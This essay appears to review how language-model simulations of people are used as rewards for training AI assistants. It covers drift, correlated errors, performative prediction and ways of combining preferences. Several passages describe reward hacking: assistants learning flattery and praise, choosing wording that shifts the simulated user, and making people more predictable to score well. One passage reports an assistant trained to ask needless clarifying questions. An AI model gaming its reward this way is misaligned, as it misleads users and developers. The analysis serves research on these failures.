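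Matching the total can be enough for a reward if u depends only on the total and the AI's outputs leave people in conditions much like those of the test. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues similarly say that such agreement is useful only for forecasting an aggregate close to the benchmark. Matching the total is not enough when the AI can act on individuals. For example, an AI mediator might persuade a few players on the grid to cooperate in order to get their neighbours to follow. Whether this works depends on the reactions that the agents got wrong, so training could reject a strategy that works on people or reinforce one that fails.

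Differences between individuals matter for the same reason. If everyone cooperates 30% of the time, a reminder might lead many of them to cooperate more often. If 30% of people always cooperate and the rest never do, the overall rate is the same, but the reminder may have no effect.

### A million agents running on one model

As with the digital twins, simulating more people does not remove an error that they all share. Suppose each agent's error has variance σ², and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ. The error in the average of N agents then has variance

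σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / N).

Adding simulated agents reduces only the part of the error that they don't share. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, averaging a million agents is no more accurate than averaging ten independent ones.

Interaction can make shared errors worse. In the sturdier office, ten people follow the AI's advice unprompted. Suppose a simulator has a 50% chance of setting each person's threshold one too high. If these errors are independent, the simulated cascade fails only when all ten of those people's thresholds are too high, which happens about once in 1,000 runs (0.5¹⁰). If the error is shared, so that either everyone's threshold is too high or nobody's is, the cascade fails half the time, even though each person's threshold is no more likely to be wrong.

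A shared model can plausibly cause such errors, since the same habits of wording and judgement affect every agent. In the Chicago study, households of the same type in the same tract even draw their decisions from a single response. Li and colleagues had three models play identical groups of personas evaluating a product page, and the share choosing a paid plan ranged from 23.2% to 93.9% depending on the model. Across 88 recorded answers, the models typically agreed about individual personas no more often than chance would predict. Averaging over several models would reduce the errors they do not share, but these figures don't show where real customers would fall.

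Using the same underlying model for the simulated users and the AI in training creates another risk. The simulated users may approve of an answer because it resembles what they would have written, even when a real person would object. Li and colleagues warn about this but did not measure it. They recommend repeating important tests with an unrelated model.

### The dispute over validation

Critics of these simulations object more to how researchers check for errors than to any particular error. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interacted. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour seemed believable, and for some of these checks researchers asked another language model. Most studies drew their conclusions from a single run, which the music experiment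 suggests is unreliable.

Even a simulation that has been compared with real data needs *operational validity*, meaning that its output is accurate enough for its purpose across the situations in which people will use it. Researchers usually simulate social media to test ranking algorithms or platform features, but they often check whether the simulated posts read like real ones. When and how users react to each other matters much more for testing an algorithm.

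Larooij and Törnberg argue that researchers could justify trust in older agent-based models by calibrating them carefully to data, or by keeping them so simple that anyone could see why the result followed, as with the thresholds in the office. Language-model agents are difficult to calibrate and too opaque to serve as simple explanations. The published version of the review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), adds that language models have learned from the scientific literature. When simulated users split into echo chambers, they may be repeating a published finding instead of providing new evidence for it.

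Defenders accept many of these faults but consider them fixable. Jacy Anthis, a visiting scholar at Stanford, argues that social scientists need faster tools because technology and society are changing so quickly (Miller, 2025, *Social Science Moves In Silico*). Luke Hewitt, who helped test GPT-4 on survey experiments, would simulate a study before running it to help choose its conditions and wording. Neither proposes doing without human participants. Larooij and Törnberg also see some promise in the method, because agents that use language might show how stories and shared meanings shape a society, which agents that follow simple rules cannot do.

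However, the defenders' best evidence concerns people responding separately, and Anthis himself includes the behaviour of large groups among the areas where language models may generalise poorly. Supplying a reward also requires broader accuracy than helping to choose between two survey questions, one of which real participants will soon answer. The simulation has to be accurate for whatever the AI produces during training, including messages unlike any that a population has received before.

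## Why predicting past behaviour does not give the effect of a new AI action

Training an AI requires knowing how changing its reply would change a person's reaction. Records of past behaviour do not directly show this. Suppose that in a fitness app's logs, users who got technical advice rated their coach higher than users who got plain advice. They may have liked the technical advice, or athletes, who rate the coach highly whichever kind they get, may have asked for it more often. If the second explanation is right, a coach that learns to give everyone technical advice will not please users any more than before. A simulator could predict every rating in the logs and still not show which explanation is right.

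### How the simulated person changes with the message

A randomised trial would settle the matter, because chance would decide who got which coach and both groups would contain about the same share of athletes. A simulated experiment can start with an even closer match, by sending two copies of the same persona to the two coaches, but Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that the copies do not stay the same. If a coach discusses training zones and recovery rates with "a 30-year-old man", the model simulating him tends to reply as the sort of man who would have such a coach.

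Write L for the traits in the persona and X for everything about the person that could affect the response, most of which the persona leaves out. A is the AI's action, and Y is now one person's response. In a randomised trial, the average response to action a among people who fit description L is

E[Y(a) | L] = the sum, over kinds of person X, of E[Y | A = a, X, L] × P(X | L).

The formula takes each kind of person's average response to the action and weights it by how common that kind is among people who fit the description. The weights do not depend on the action, because each person's kind was fixed before the trial began.

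A language model has both the persona and the action in front of it when it generates a response, and it infers the missing traits from both. Its average is

E[Y | A = a, L] = the sum, over kinds of person X, of E[Y | A = a, X, L] × P(X | A = a, L).

Only the weights have changed, and they now reflect how common each kind of person is among people who both fit the description and are in this conversation. Lin and colleagues say that this works against the arrow of time, because an event during the experiment changes who the person was before it.

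In an invented example, athletes rate any coach 8 and everyone else rates any coach 5, so switching coaches has no true effect on ratings. But the simulator infers that the user is an athlete 80% of the time when the coach is technical and 20% of the time when the coach is plain. The simulated ratings therefore average 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4 for the technical coach and 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.6 for the plain one. The simulation shows an effect of 1.8 points, all of it from user drift.

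The model's inference is sensible as a prediction, because if technical coaching mostly goes to athletes in real life, a model that ignored this would predict real transcripts less well. The inference becomes an error only when a developer treats the result as the effect of switching coaches.

Lin and colleagues show that, when each action is equally likely,

true effect = simulated effect − average selection bias.

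The *selection bias* is the change in the average response when one inferred population is swapped for the other and the action stays the same. In the example it is 1.8, which leaves a true effect of 0.

This bias can do more damage in training than the doubled effects in the earlier health-check example, because it can reverse a ranking. Suppose the technical coach annoys people and lowers everyone's rating by one point. Its simulated average is then 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4, which is still higher than the plain coach's 5.6. A policy trained on these ratings would learn to talk technically, because doing so replaces the simulated client with one who gives higher scores.

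### Asking questions the message should not affect

Nobody can observe all of a simulated person's traits, but a developer can ask about some of them. Lin and colleagues do this with *negative control outcomes*, which they borrow from epidemiology. These are answers that the action could not change in a real trial but that depend on traits the persona leaves out. For example, reading a political statement does not change a person's race. If simulated people who read one statement report a different mix of races from those who read another, the two groups no longer represent the same population. Lin and colleagues measure the difference between the groups' answers with the total variation distance, which SimBench also uses.

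The researchers tested six models. In a survey experiment, each simulated person started with only an age and a sex. The person read one of two statements, either that border security should be a top concern or that immigration enforcement should matter less than reform, then said how much of a priority reducing illegal immigration should be. In separate branches of the conversation, the researchers asked about the person's race, citizenship, party and ideology, and about five other political issues. In two further experiments, a recommendation agent praised or criticised a book or film, and simulated users said how likely they were to read or watch it. The researchers again used separate branches to ask about the users' background and whether they had heard of the title.

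Most combinations of model and task showed substantial drift. The measure overstates drift somewhat, because two small samples from the same population will differ by chance. Some control questions are also imperfect, because the statement being tested could change the true answer. A statement about border security could not change someone's race or citizenship, but it might change how high a priority they give to terrorism.

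Lin and colleagues suspect that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring who would be in a given conversation. The evidence is mixed. The two oldest and smallest models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, drifted very little in the film experiment. But GPT-OSS-20B often refused to answer, which can hide drift. In the survey, however, Gemma-3-4B drifted more than any other model.

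To reduce drift, the researchers asked the simulated people for more details about themselves after each version of the action. They pooled the answers from both versions, drew one set at random and wrote it into the persona for both. They added details two at a time, starting with general demographics and ending with 20 questions about the topic, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants.

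In the survey, drift was lower for every model once the researchers had added all the details, though for several it first rose when they added region, income, education and marital status. It fell when they added religion and the questions about the topic. In the book and film experiments, drift fell clearly for many models but barely changed for others, mainly GPT-OSS. The simulated effects also shifted as the researchers added the first details and then settled, which suggests that drift had been distorting them.

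The simulated effect can settle on a wrong value, and Lin and colleagues did not compare their effects with those in real people. Their method also needs questions that suit the action and the outcome. Researchers can choose these for one planned experiment, but during training the policy keeps producing new messages, each of which may imply something different about the user and so need different questions.

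### An earlier result with grocery prices

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had already found this problem in a simpler setting. In the paper's current version, which uses newer models than the 2023 original, GPT-4o-mini played a shopper looking at one of 40 grocery products, at 11 prices from zero to twice the normal price. When the price was raised, the model's estimates of what the shopper had paid last time, what a competing brand cost and how many days remained before the product expired also rose. High prices often do go with expensive rivals in real shops, but an experiment should hold all these other factors fixed.

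Gui and Toubia asked the same purchase question of 1,000 people recruited to represent the US population. As the price rose, fewer people said they would buy, but simulated demand first rose and then fell, even when the researchers excluded the price of zero. A shop that relied on the simulation would have concluded that raising a low price would increase sales.

Adding details to the persona made the simulation more accurate at first, then less accurate. With 14 demographic facts, the simulated chance of buying was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how readily the person spends money cut the error to 9.7 points. With further traits, such as risk aversion, financial literacy and personality, the error rose back to about 19 points.

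Their explanation is that simulated shoppers give too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. When they fixed a rival's price, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and refused it otherwise. Real shoppers often don't notice the rival's price. This is a reason to add a few relevant details to the prompt, as Lin and colleagues also advise, instead of everything the developer knows.

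Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous question. "The price is $4. Do you buy?" can mean "what do shoppers do when the price happens to be $4?" or "what would they do if someone set it to $4?" In the notation of causal inference, these are P(Y | D) and P(Y | do(D)), where D is the price. If the two answers differ and the prompt doesn't specify which question is meant, the model's answer will be wrong for at least one of them, however good the model is.

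A revised prompt stated that the price had been drawn at random and that the customer did not know this. Errors fell for every model tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. The revised prompt also asked the model to act as an expert predicting a customer's behaviour rather than as the customer, so the change of role may explain part of the improvement.

Stating the experimental design mattered most when the training data included ordinary purchase records. Gui and Toubia fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on their human survey and tested it on types of product it had not seen. They then repeated this with Amazon shopping histories, which record only purchases, added to the training data. When the prompts did not mention randomisation, the extra data raised the average error from 13.4 to 23.3 percentage points. When both the training examples and the test prompts stated the design, the error rose only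 from 11.3 to 12.0. More data about past behaviour can therefore make a simulator worse at predicting effects if nothing marks which data came from an experiment.

### When people adjust to the AI

A simulator that kept its simulated people the same could still fail, because real people change their behaviour when the system they deal with changes. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about government policy in 1976. Past data had shown lower unemployment when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could raise employment by allowing more inflation. But once workers and firms expect inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the old relationship no longer holds. The *Lucas critique* is that a pattern in past data may not hold under a policy designed to exploit it, because people's decisions depend partly on the policy.

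Suppose an AI assistant seldom praises users' writing, and users are pleased when it does because they take it as a sign that their work is good. A simulator fitted to those conversations predicts that praise raises satisfaction, so training makes the assistant praise nearly everything. Users notice and stop caring about the praise. The simulator's predictions were right for the old assistant but don't apply to the one that training produced.

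Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a mathematical treatment. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that considers an applicant risky will charge a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Let θ be the parameters of the predictive model and D(θ) the distribution of people and outcomes that results when that model is in use. The *performative risk* is

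PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ),

where Z is a person's features and outcome, and ℓ measures the prediction error. Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed distribution D. Here, changing θ changes both the predictions and the data that the model will face.

The same notation applies to an AI policy. A simulator learns from reactions to the old policy, drawn from D(θ_old), but training produces a new policy, which will face reactions drawn from D(θ_new). A developer can respond by releasing the new policy, collecting fresh reactions and training again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of a predictor converges if the loss function is well behaved and a small change in the model never changes the population too much. If either condition fails, retraining may never converge.

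Even when repeated updates settle on a forecast, that forecast may not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin, but it could equally describe a gym that tells members how likely they are to renew. Suppose that if the gym tells everyone 50%, then 70% of keen members and 30% of reluctant ones renew. Each ten-point change in the forecast moves the renewal rate two points in the same direction, so if the gym tells keen members 70%, then 74% of them renew. After enough updates, the forecast for keen members reaches 75%, and 75% of them renew. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* when it best fits the data that its own use produces, as this one does.

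Exaggerated forecasts can have a smaller average squared error, though. If the gym tells keen members they have an 83% chance of renewing and reluctant members they have a 17% chance, about 77% and 23% renew. The error falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because members within each group behave more alike. A system rewarded only for accurate prediction can therefore earn more reward by making people more predictable.

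A person in their sixth month with an assistant may react differently from a person in their first week, even if the assistant has not changed. This framework leaves that out, because it assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, whenever someone uses it.

### Outputs that nobody has reacted to yet

Companies would like to use simulated responses in place of some A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of a product on real users. Three Spotify researchers, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, determine when this could work. A developer can learn from past experiments how to convert simulated responses into human ones, so the two need not match, but the conversion requires two assumptions.

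The first assumption, *surrogacy*, is that the simulated response captures everything about the action that affects people. Once a developer knows that response and the person's background, knowing which version the person saw should not help predict the person's real response. The second assumption, *comparability*, is that simulated and human responses are related in the same way in the new experiment as in the old ones.

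A simulator that predicts past behaviour well can still fail when an AI does something new. Suppose that when a simulator gave a coach's past messages a 4 out of 5, about 60% of real clients completed their exercise plan. Training then produces messages that promise quick results. These also score 4, but only 30% of clients finish, because the rest give up when the results don't come. The score doesn't capture this effect of the promise, and the past messages would not have revealed it.

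Persson and colleagues explain that ordinary usage logs are of little help in predicting how people will react to a change in a product. A model trained only on general text has little basis for such predictions. Fine-tuning it on the product's logs makes it behave more like the product's users, but if they all saw the same version, the logs contain no examples of what a change does. Records from past experiments that show which version each person saw make better predictions more likely, particularly when the new change is similar to the old ones.

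Developers can test surrogacy on past experiments. A failure is informative, but a pass does not show that surrogacy holds for an untried action. In a numerical check with invented data, Persson and colleagues fitted a conversion to two old treatments and applied it to a new one that affected people partly through a route the simulated response missed. The estimate was 0.12 too high for the old comparison and 0.14 too low for the new one. The errors were similar in size but opposite in direction, so a developer who subtracted the known error from the new estimate would have made it worse.

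Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a plain-language account of the same work, concludes that simulation is hardest to justify where it would be most useful. A company that has already run a thousand headline tests gains little from simulating another. It would gain far more from knowing how people will react to an assistant that starts conversations, but if no assistant has done this, the simulator has to extrapolate from messages sent by friends, employers and advertisers.

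### Effects that take months

Chat logs usually end when the user closes the conversation. If someone uses an assistant to write all their code and can no longer write it unaided a year later, the logs show only a series of fulfilled requests. Even records covering the whole year would not establish the cause. For example, if lonely people talk to companion chatbots more, heavy use will correlate with loneliness whether or not the chatbots make anyone lonelier.

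Persson and colleagues note that simulating a long-term effect takes two steps. The simulated reaction has to stand in for the person's immediate reaction, and the immediate reaction has to stand in for the later outcome. The second step is difficult even with real participants. For skill loss, the immediate reaction may suggest the opposite of the later outcome, because the help people like most now could teach them least.

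Researchers have only begun to test simulations of behaviour that lasts longer than a conversation. In *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (September 2026), Cheng, Yang and colleagues filmed a shared office for a working week and collected 43 hours of activity. They simulated the five people who were there most, using six methods and three language models. The simulated workers chose among six activities, such as using a computer, talking or taking a break.

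When the language model chose each activity, as it did in four of the methods, the simulated people divided their time quite differently from the real ones, with gaps of 0.19 to 0.24 on a measure where 0 means an exact match. Using the workers' own descriptions of themselves worked no better than using a name and pronouns. The other two methods reduced the gap to 0.01 by using statistics from each person's recorded days, such as what they usually did next and at what time.

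But these statistical methods produced days that were far too broken up. Real people changed activity about 27 times a day, and simulated people made 32 to 38 more changes than that. All six methods also made each person's days too similar, with about a fifth to two-thirds of the real variation between days. As in the population simulations, group averages looked more accurate than individuals did.

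These results come from five people in one office, and in the main test the simulators had to reproduce the same days their statistics came from. The best match on time use therefore came from methods that mostly copied old habits. If an AI took over half of these people's computer work, the recorded habits would not show what they would do instead. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator matched to observed activity may not reproduce how people behave when conditions change, because the recordings do not show why people did what they did. A week is also too short to observe dependence or the loss of a skill, and the study did not try to measure either.

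### What successful predictions of experiments prove

Good simulators do predict the results of experiments, including unpublished ones, as GPT-4 did in the *Nature* study. This is a serious objection to the claim that a model trained on ordinary text can't learn about causes, because such text includes reports of experiments, advice about persuasion and people's own explanations of why they changed their minds. User drift can also be small when a message gives few clues about who would receive it. The model is then unlikely to change the person it simulates, and the simulated effect can be close to the real one.

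Tests on commercial experiments only partly support the reply. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) simulated 67 past marketing tests from a large online shop, using 1,000 agents per test, each based on a real customer. The simulation got the direction of the effect right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of its apparent mistakes may not be mistakes, because many of the real effects were small and uncertain. But its typical error in effect size was several times the median real effect. When Hut and Masoero sorted the results into launch, reject and undecided, the simulation agreed with the real data in 41% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing.

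Each agent saw both versions of the advertisement, so differences between groups of agents could not distort the comparison. This raised the accuracy of predicting the direction of the effect from 65% to 70%. However, the model may infer a different customer each time it is given the same profile, and the study did not test for this.

In other experiments, simulated effects have been too small. Persson and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to predict how often people would click on headlines from the website Upworthy. In 417 real tests, phrasing a headline as a question lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The model's raw predictions showed a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. Spotify describes headlines as a nearly ideal case for simulation, since the treatment is a short text and the outcome is a click. GPT-4's simulated effects in the *Nature* study were about twice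 the real ones, so no single correction factor would work for every simulator and task.

All of these experiments tested materials that people had written or designed, usually of a familiar kind, and most measured responses soon after people saw them, so participants had little time to learn what the sender was trying to do. Accurate predictions under these conditions are a good reason to use a simulator to shortlist messages for a human test. Training is different because it searches for whatever the simulator scores highly, which leads to overoptimisation when those scores are wrong. The experiments also included nobody who had talked to an assistant every day for a year, so they provide almost no evidence about such people.

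## Turning simulated reactions into a reward

A simulator usually produces text, which the developer has to convert into a number to use as a reward. Suppose a health coach suggests a daily walk and the simulated client replies "ok, I'll give it a go". The developer has to define u(y), the value of that response. It could be 1 because the client agreed, 4 out of 5 if the simulator also produces a rating, or close to 0 if a judge reads the reply as a polite way of ending the conversation. Training with each definition would produce a different coach, even if the simulator had predicted the reply perfectly.

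### What to measure

A choice, such as a purchase or a vote, is hard to misread, but it shows only which option a person preferred, not by how much. A rating shows strength of feeling, though people use rating scales differently, and the models in the customer-service tests rated agents too generously. Task success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the conversation, but measuring it requires a known right answer.

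A developer can also have a judge read the whole exchange. Suh and colleagues had two language models score each finished conversation from 0 to 10 and used the average as the reward. The judges were given a summary of what the user wanted, which the assistant did not see, so they could give a low score to a fluent answer to the wrong question. An assistant can still learn to produce whatever those two models score highly, so the researchers used three different models as judges when they tested the trained assistants.

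Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, rewarded an assistant for improving a simulated user's mood. DeepSeek-V3 played users who each had a persona, a situation, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the assistant, the simulator reasoned about how the reply would make this user feel, updated an emotion score between 0 and 100, and wrote the user's next message. The conversation ended when the user's emotional goal had been met, when the score fell to 0, or after ten turns. The reward was

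r = e_T / 100,

where e_T is the emotion score at the end.

The assistant was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. After training on 500 scenarios, its average score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%, and the assistant lost little of its mathematical ability.

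Wang and colleagues call these rewards "verifiable" because the simulator follows set reasoning steps to derive each change in the score from the persona and the conversation. But nothing outside the simulator confirms that a person would feel that way. DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing. The assistant clearly learned to raise this model's emotion scores, but that is weak evidence that it would comfort a person in distress.

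The reward also depends on what the simulated users want. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the assistant to agree. Agreeing is probably the easiest way to raise the score in these scenarios, whether or not the user is right. In other scenarios, the user hopes for help examining their own part in what happened. The mix of scenarios therefore affects how often flattery raises the score.

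Training with a harsher simulator produced a worse assistant. Wang and colleagues built a version whose users revealed less about their feelings and accepted 33.1% of the assistant's approaches, compared with 52.4% for the standard version. The assistant trained with it scored 66.4 on the standard test instead of 79.2. Even when tested with the harsher users, it scored 44.7, compared with 59.6 for the assistant trained with the standard users. The researchers suggest that an assistant early in training has little to learn from if it almost never gets a good reaction. Making simulated users more demanding, as real customers often are, may therefore work better once the assistant has some skill.

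### When to measure it

Suppose a client rates one coach 2, 3 and 5 over three turns and another coach 4 each time. The second coach has the higher first rating and the higher average, but the first coach has the higher final rating. RLVER uses only the final score, so an assistant loses no reward for upsetting someone early if it repairs the damage before the end.

Measuring the reaction immediately has the opposite problem, because a reply that pays off later can look unhelpful at first. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, calculate a reward for each reply from simulations of what happens next:

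1. The assistant generates a candidate reply to the conversation so far.
2. GPT-4o-mini, playing a user with a particular goal, responds, and the conversation continues for up to two more turns. The system simulates three such continuations.
3. The system extracts the finished document, code or answer from each continuation and scores it against a reference solution.
4. It subtracts a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write, and adds a language-model judge's score from 0 to 1 for how well the assistant engaged with the user.
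5. The average of the three totals is the reward for the original reply.

In symbols, for a reply m, the conversation so far h, and the user's goal g,

MR(m | h, g) = the average of R*(h, m, f | g), over simulated continuations f,

R* = task score − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + judge's score.

MR stands for *multiturn-aware reward*, and λ sets how heavily length is penalized. For coding and mathematics, λ is 0.0005, so the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 at 2,000 tokens. Training then makes replies with higher rewards more likely. The formula does not include the simulated user's opinion of the assistant, but the user's reactions affect the reward by determining where the conversation goes.

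In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately gives code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user did not request. The other asks what the user needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the code. An immediate check of task success gives both replies zero, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. The multiturn reward is much higher for the question, because the simulated user's answer leads to a correct function.

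Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way. In simulated conversations, one trained version passed 13.0% of coding tests, up from 9.3% for the original model, and its accuracy on hard mathematics problems was 16.5%, up from 11.0%. The original model reached 11.0% and 12.5% when instructed to ask questions.

The researchers also tested the method on people by having 201 online workers write a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight turns with one of three assistants. They report that CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and that its users spent 10.4% less time than users of the original model. This is good evidence that the method can help with writing, though nobody tested the coding and mathematics gains on people.

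The trained assistant may ask too many questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 52.8% of ambiguous cases, up from 16.3%, but it answered unambiguous questions directly only 72.3% of the time, down from 90.4%. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given. The simulator may have encouraged this. It had access to the finished article or problem the user had in mind, so it nearly always had a useful answer, whereas a real user may not yet know what tone they want, for example.

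### Using the simulator's rating instead of a judge

CollabLLM's reward requires a reference solution, which most everyday conversations lack. Developers usually use a judge model instead, but running a large one after every reply takes a lot of compute. In October 2026, Naous and colleagues tested whether their simulator's private satisfaction rating could replace the judge. A simulator with 4 billion parameters talked to a small Qwen assistant for three turns, and the reward was the average of the simulator's ratings. In a second version, a separate judge with 14 billion parameters supplied the ratings.

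The assistant trained on the simulator's own ratings met 41.4% of the requirements on a checklist of real users' tasks. The one trained with the judge met 41.1%, and the assistant met 28.8% before training. The difference between the two trained assistants is smaller than the variation between repeated tests. The practical benefit of dropping the judge is that training takes less than half the computation.

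An ordinary assistant model told to play a user and give ratings worked nearly as well, at 40.5%. On this test, the choice of simulator and reward mattered much less than whether the assistant received this kind of training. A language model checked the requirements, so the result doesn't show whether people would notice the improvement.

The simulator's ratings only roughly track what people think. In 909 conversations that real users had rated, the correlation between their ratings and those of the 4-billion-parameter simulator was 0.38, and simulators up to seven times larger did no better than 0.40. The correlation was higher for mathematics tutoring (0.44) than for writing documents (0.27), where quality is more a matter of taste. The simulator's ratings may be inaccurate partly because it learned from another model's guesses about how satisfied users were. Those guesses were based on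 what users typed next, and users don't always show disappointment in what they type.

### Combining people who disagree

So far R(a) has been an average over people, but there are other ways to combine their reactions. Suppose everyone would give output A a 6, while 70% of people would give output B a 9 and 30% would give it a 1. The table compares the outputs under four rules, first with these reactions and then with a simulator that predicts the minority would give B a 5 instead of a 1.

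| Rule | A | B, real reactions | Choice | B, softened reactions | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 6 | 6.6 | B | 7.8 | B |
| Share who prefer it | 30% | 70% | B | 70% | B |
| Worst-off person's score | 6 | 1 | A | 5 | A |
| Geometric mean | 6 | 4.7 | A | 7.5 | B |

Softening the reaction doesn't change the choice under the mean, majority or worst-off rules, but B's lead on the mean triples from 0.6 to 1.8, and A's lead under the worst-off rule shrinks from 5 points to 1. Majority rule is unaffected because it doesn't depend on how strongly anyone feels. As with the health-check messages, a wrong margin can change the choice once the reward also includes a fixed penalty.

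The *geometric mean*, which multiplies everyone's scores and takes the nth root for n people, does change its choice. It is one of a family of rules that Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used to combine predicted reactions:

W = [the average of uᵢ^(1 − α)]^(1 / (1 − α)).

Here uᵢ is person i's score, and α sets how strongly the rule penalizes inequality. Setting α = 0 gives the mean, the limit as α approaches 1 gives the geometric mean, and the limit as α grows without bound gives the worst-off rule. The choice switches from B to A at an α of about 0.37 with the real reactions, but only at about 7.3 with the softened ones. A developer who chose any value in between to protect the minority would get the wrong output with no sign of failure.

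The worst-off rule is the most cautious of the four, but it relies heavily on the simulator representing unusual people. If the simulated population includes no one from the minority, as happened with some answers in Pew's synthetic polls, B scores 9 for everybody and every rule chooses it. Under this rule, one badly simulated person who dislikes everything can also decide the outcome.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on many people's pooled judgements optimises an implicit rule for combining them, even if its developers didn't choose one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says this rule is close to a *Borda count*, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the other answers in 60% of comparisons.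 Y beats X in only 40% but beats Z every time, so it wins 70% on average. The reward model therefore scores Y highest, even though most people prefer X. With only A and B to compare, the reward model would favour B and learn nothing about how much the minority hates it.

Training can widen these differences. A strongly optimised policy may concentrate on the few outputs that score highest, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that this amplifies majority views. In the example, B leads only narrowly on the mean, but the trained policy could give everyone B nearly all the time.

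When each person can receive a different output, the AI can avoid part of the conflict. Giving B to the people who like it and A to the rest would raise the mean to 8.1, with nobody below 6. This requires predicting who prefers which output, which current digital twins do poorly. It is also impossible when the output is shared, such as a public policy or a statement on behalf of a group. Better simulation cannot settle which rule to use in those cases, because the rules express different views of what is fair. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that predictive performance alone is not enough to justify the rule in high-stakes uses, which may need public participation or institutional approval.

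### A redistribution rule that people voted for

An early experiment used votes as the reward. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) studied a four-player game. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received an equal, smaller amount, except in one version where all four received 10. Players chose how much to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60%. A rule then divided the fund among them. After playing under two different rules, players voted for the one they wanted to play under again.

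The researchers used about 4,000 sets of pilot data to train neural networks that imitated how people contributed and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that won the most votes from these virtual players. They tested the rule on new people, added the results to the data and repeated the process. The final rule paid people according to the share of their own coins they had contributed, but returned almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half.

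Real players preferred it to three standard rules. It won 66.2% of votes against an equal split and 60.8% against a rule that gave each player the return on their own contribution. It won 54.5% against a rule that rewarded contributions relative to a player's means, but had no reliable advantage over that rule when starting wealth was most unequal. It also won 63.3% of votes against human referees who had trained for about an hour and were paid for each vote they won.

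Koster and colleagues also showed that realistic simulation made a difference. They trained a second rule with virtual players who maximised their own earnings. When wealth was unequal, this rule favoured the three poorer players, who were the majority, and neglected the rich one. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less, and 57.2% of people preferred the rule trained on imitations of human players. When everyone started with the same amount, the two rules did about equally well.

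These simulated players had an unusually easy task, because they only had to choose a whole number of coins and cast a vote, and the researchers had thousands of records of people doing that. The researchers also repeatedly tested new rules on people, so they relied less on how people had behaved under old ones. The result is strong evidence for the method in this game, but a chat assistant can produce far more kinds of output, and comparable data on how people respond is seldom available. Koster and colleagues also warn that rewarding votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense. This danger was smaller in their game than it would often be elsewhere, because the disadvantaged players were the majority.

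### Predicting who will endorse a statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the *Habermas Machine*, which uses predicted reactions to address political disagreement. Participants in small groups in the United Kingdom each privately wrote a short opinion on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then generated many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them, based on that person's opinion. The system used the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election, with a voting rule that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

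Participants, rather than simulated voters, then ranked the leading statements and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to generate revised versions for another vote. In a comparison with 75 human mediators, who were trained and paid for success but were not professionals, participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. In three other sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68% of the time.

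The system's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. Tessler and colleagues estimated how much weight each statement gave to each side of a disagreement. The minority made up 29% of participants on average, and the first statements gave its views a weight of 0.29. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36. The increase came from what dissenting participants wrote, so it can't be attributed entirely to the simulated election.

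The rule for combining people's reactions mattered less here than in the example of A and B. In their earlier version of the system, Bakker and colleagues compared the mean, the geometric mean and the worst-off rule and found no reliable difference in participants' average or lowest agreement. This may be because the system chose among statements already designed as compromises, few of which would have delighted most of the group and appalled the rest.

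The predictions were also narrower than those a general assistant would need. The model predicted one person's view of a short statement minutes after that person had explained their opinion, and its training data came from other people who had done the same task. Groups had at most five members, and every participant lived in the United Kingdom. The system did not check facts, so a group that shared a false belief could have received a statement repeating it and unanimously endorsed that statement.

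## What training against a simulator does for real users

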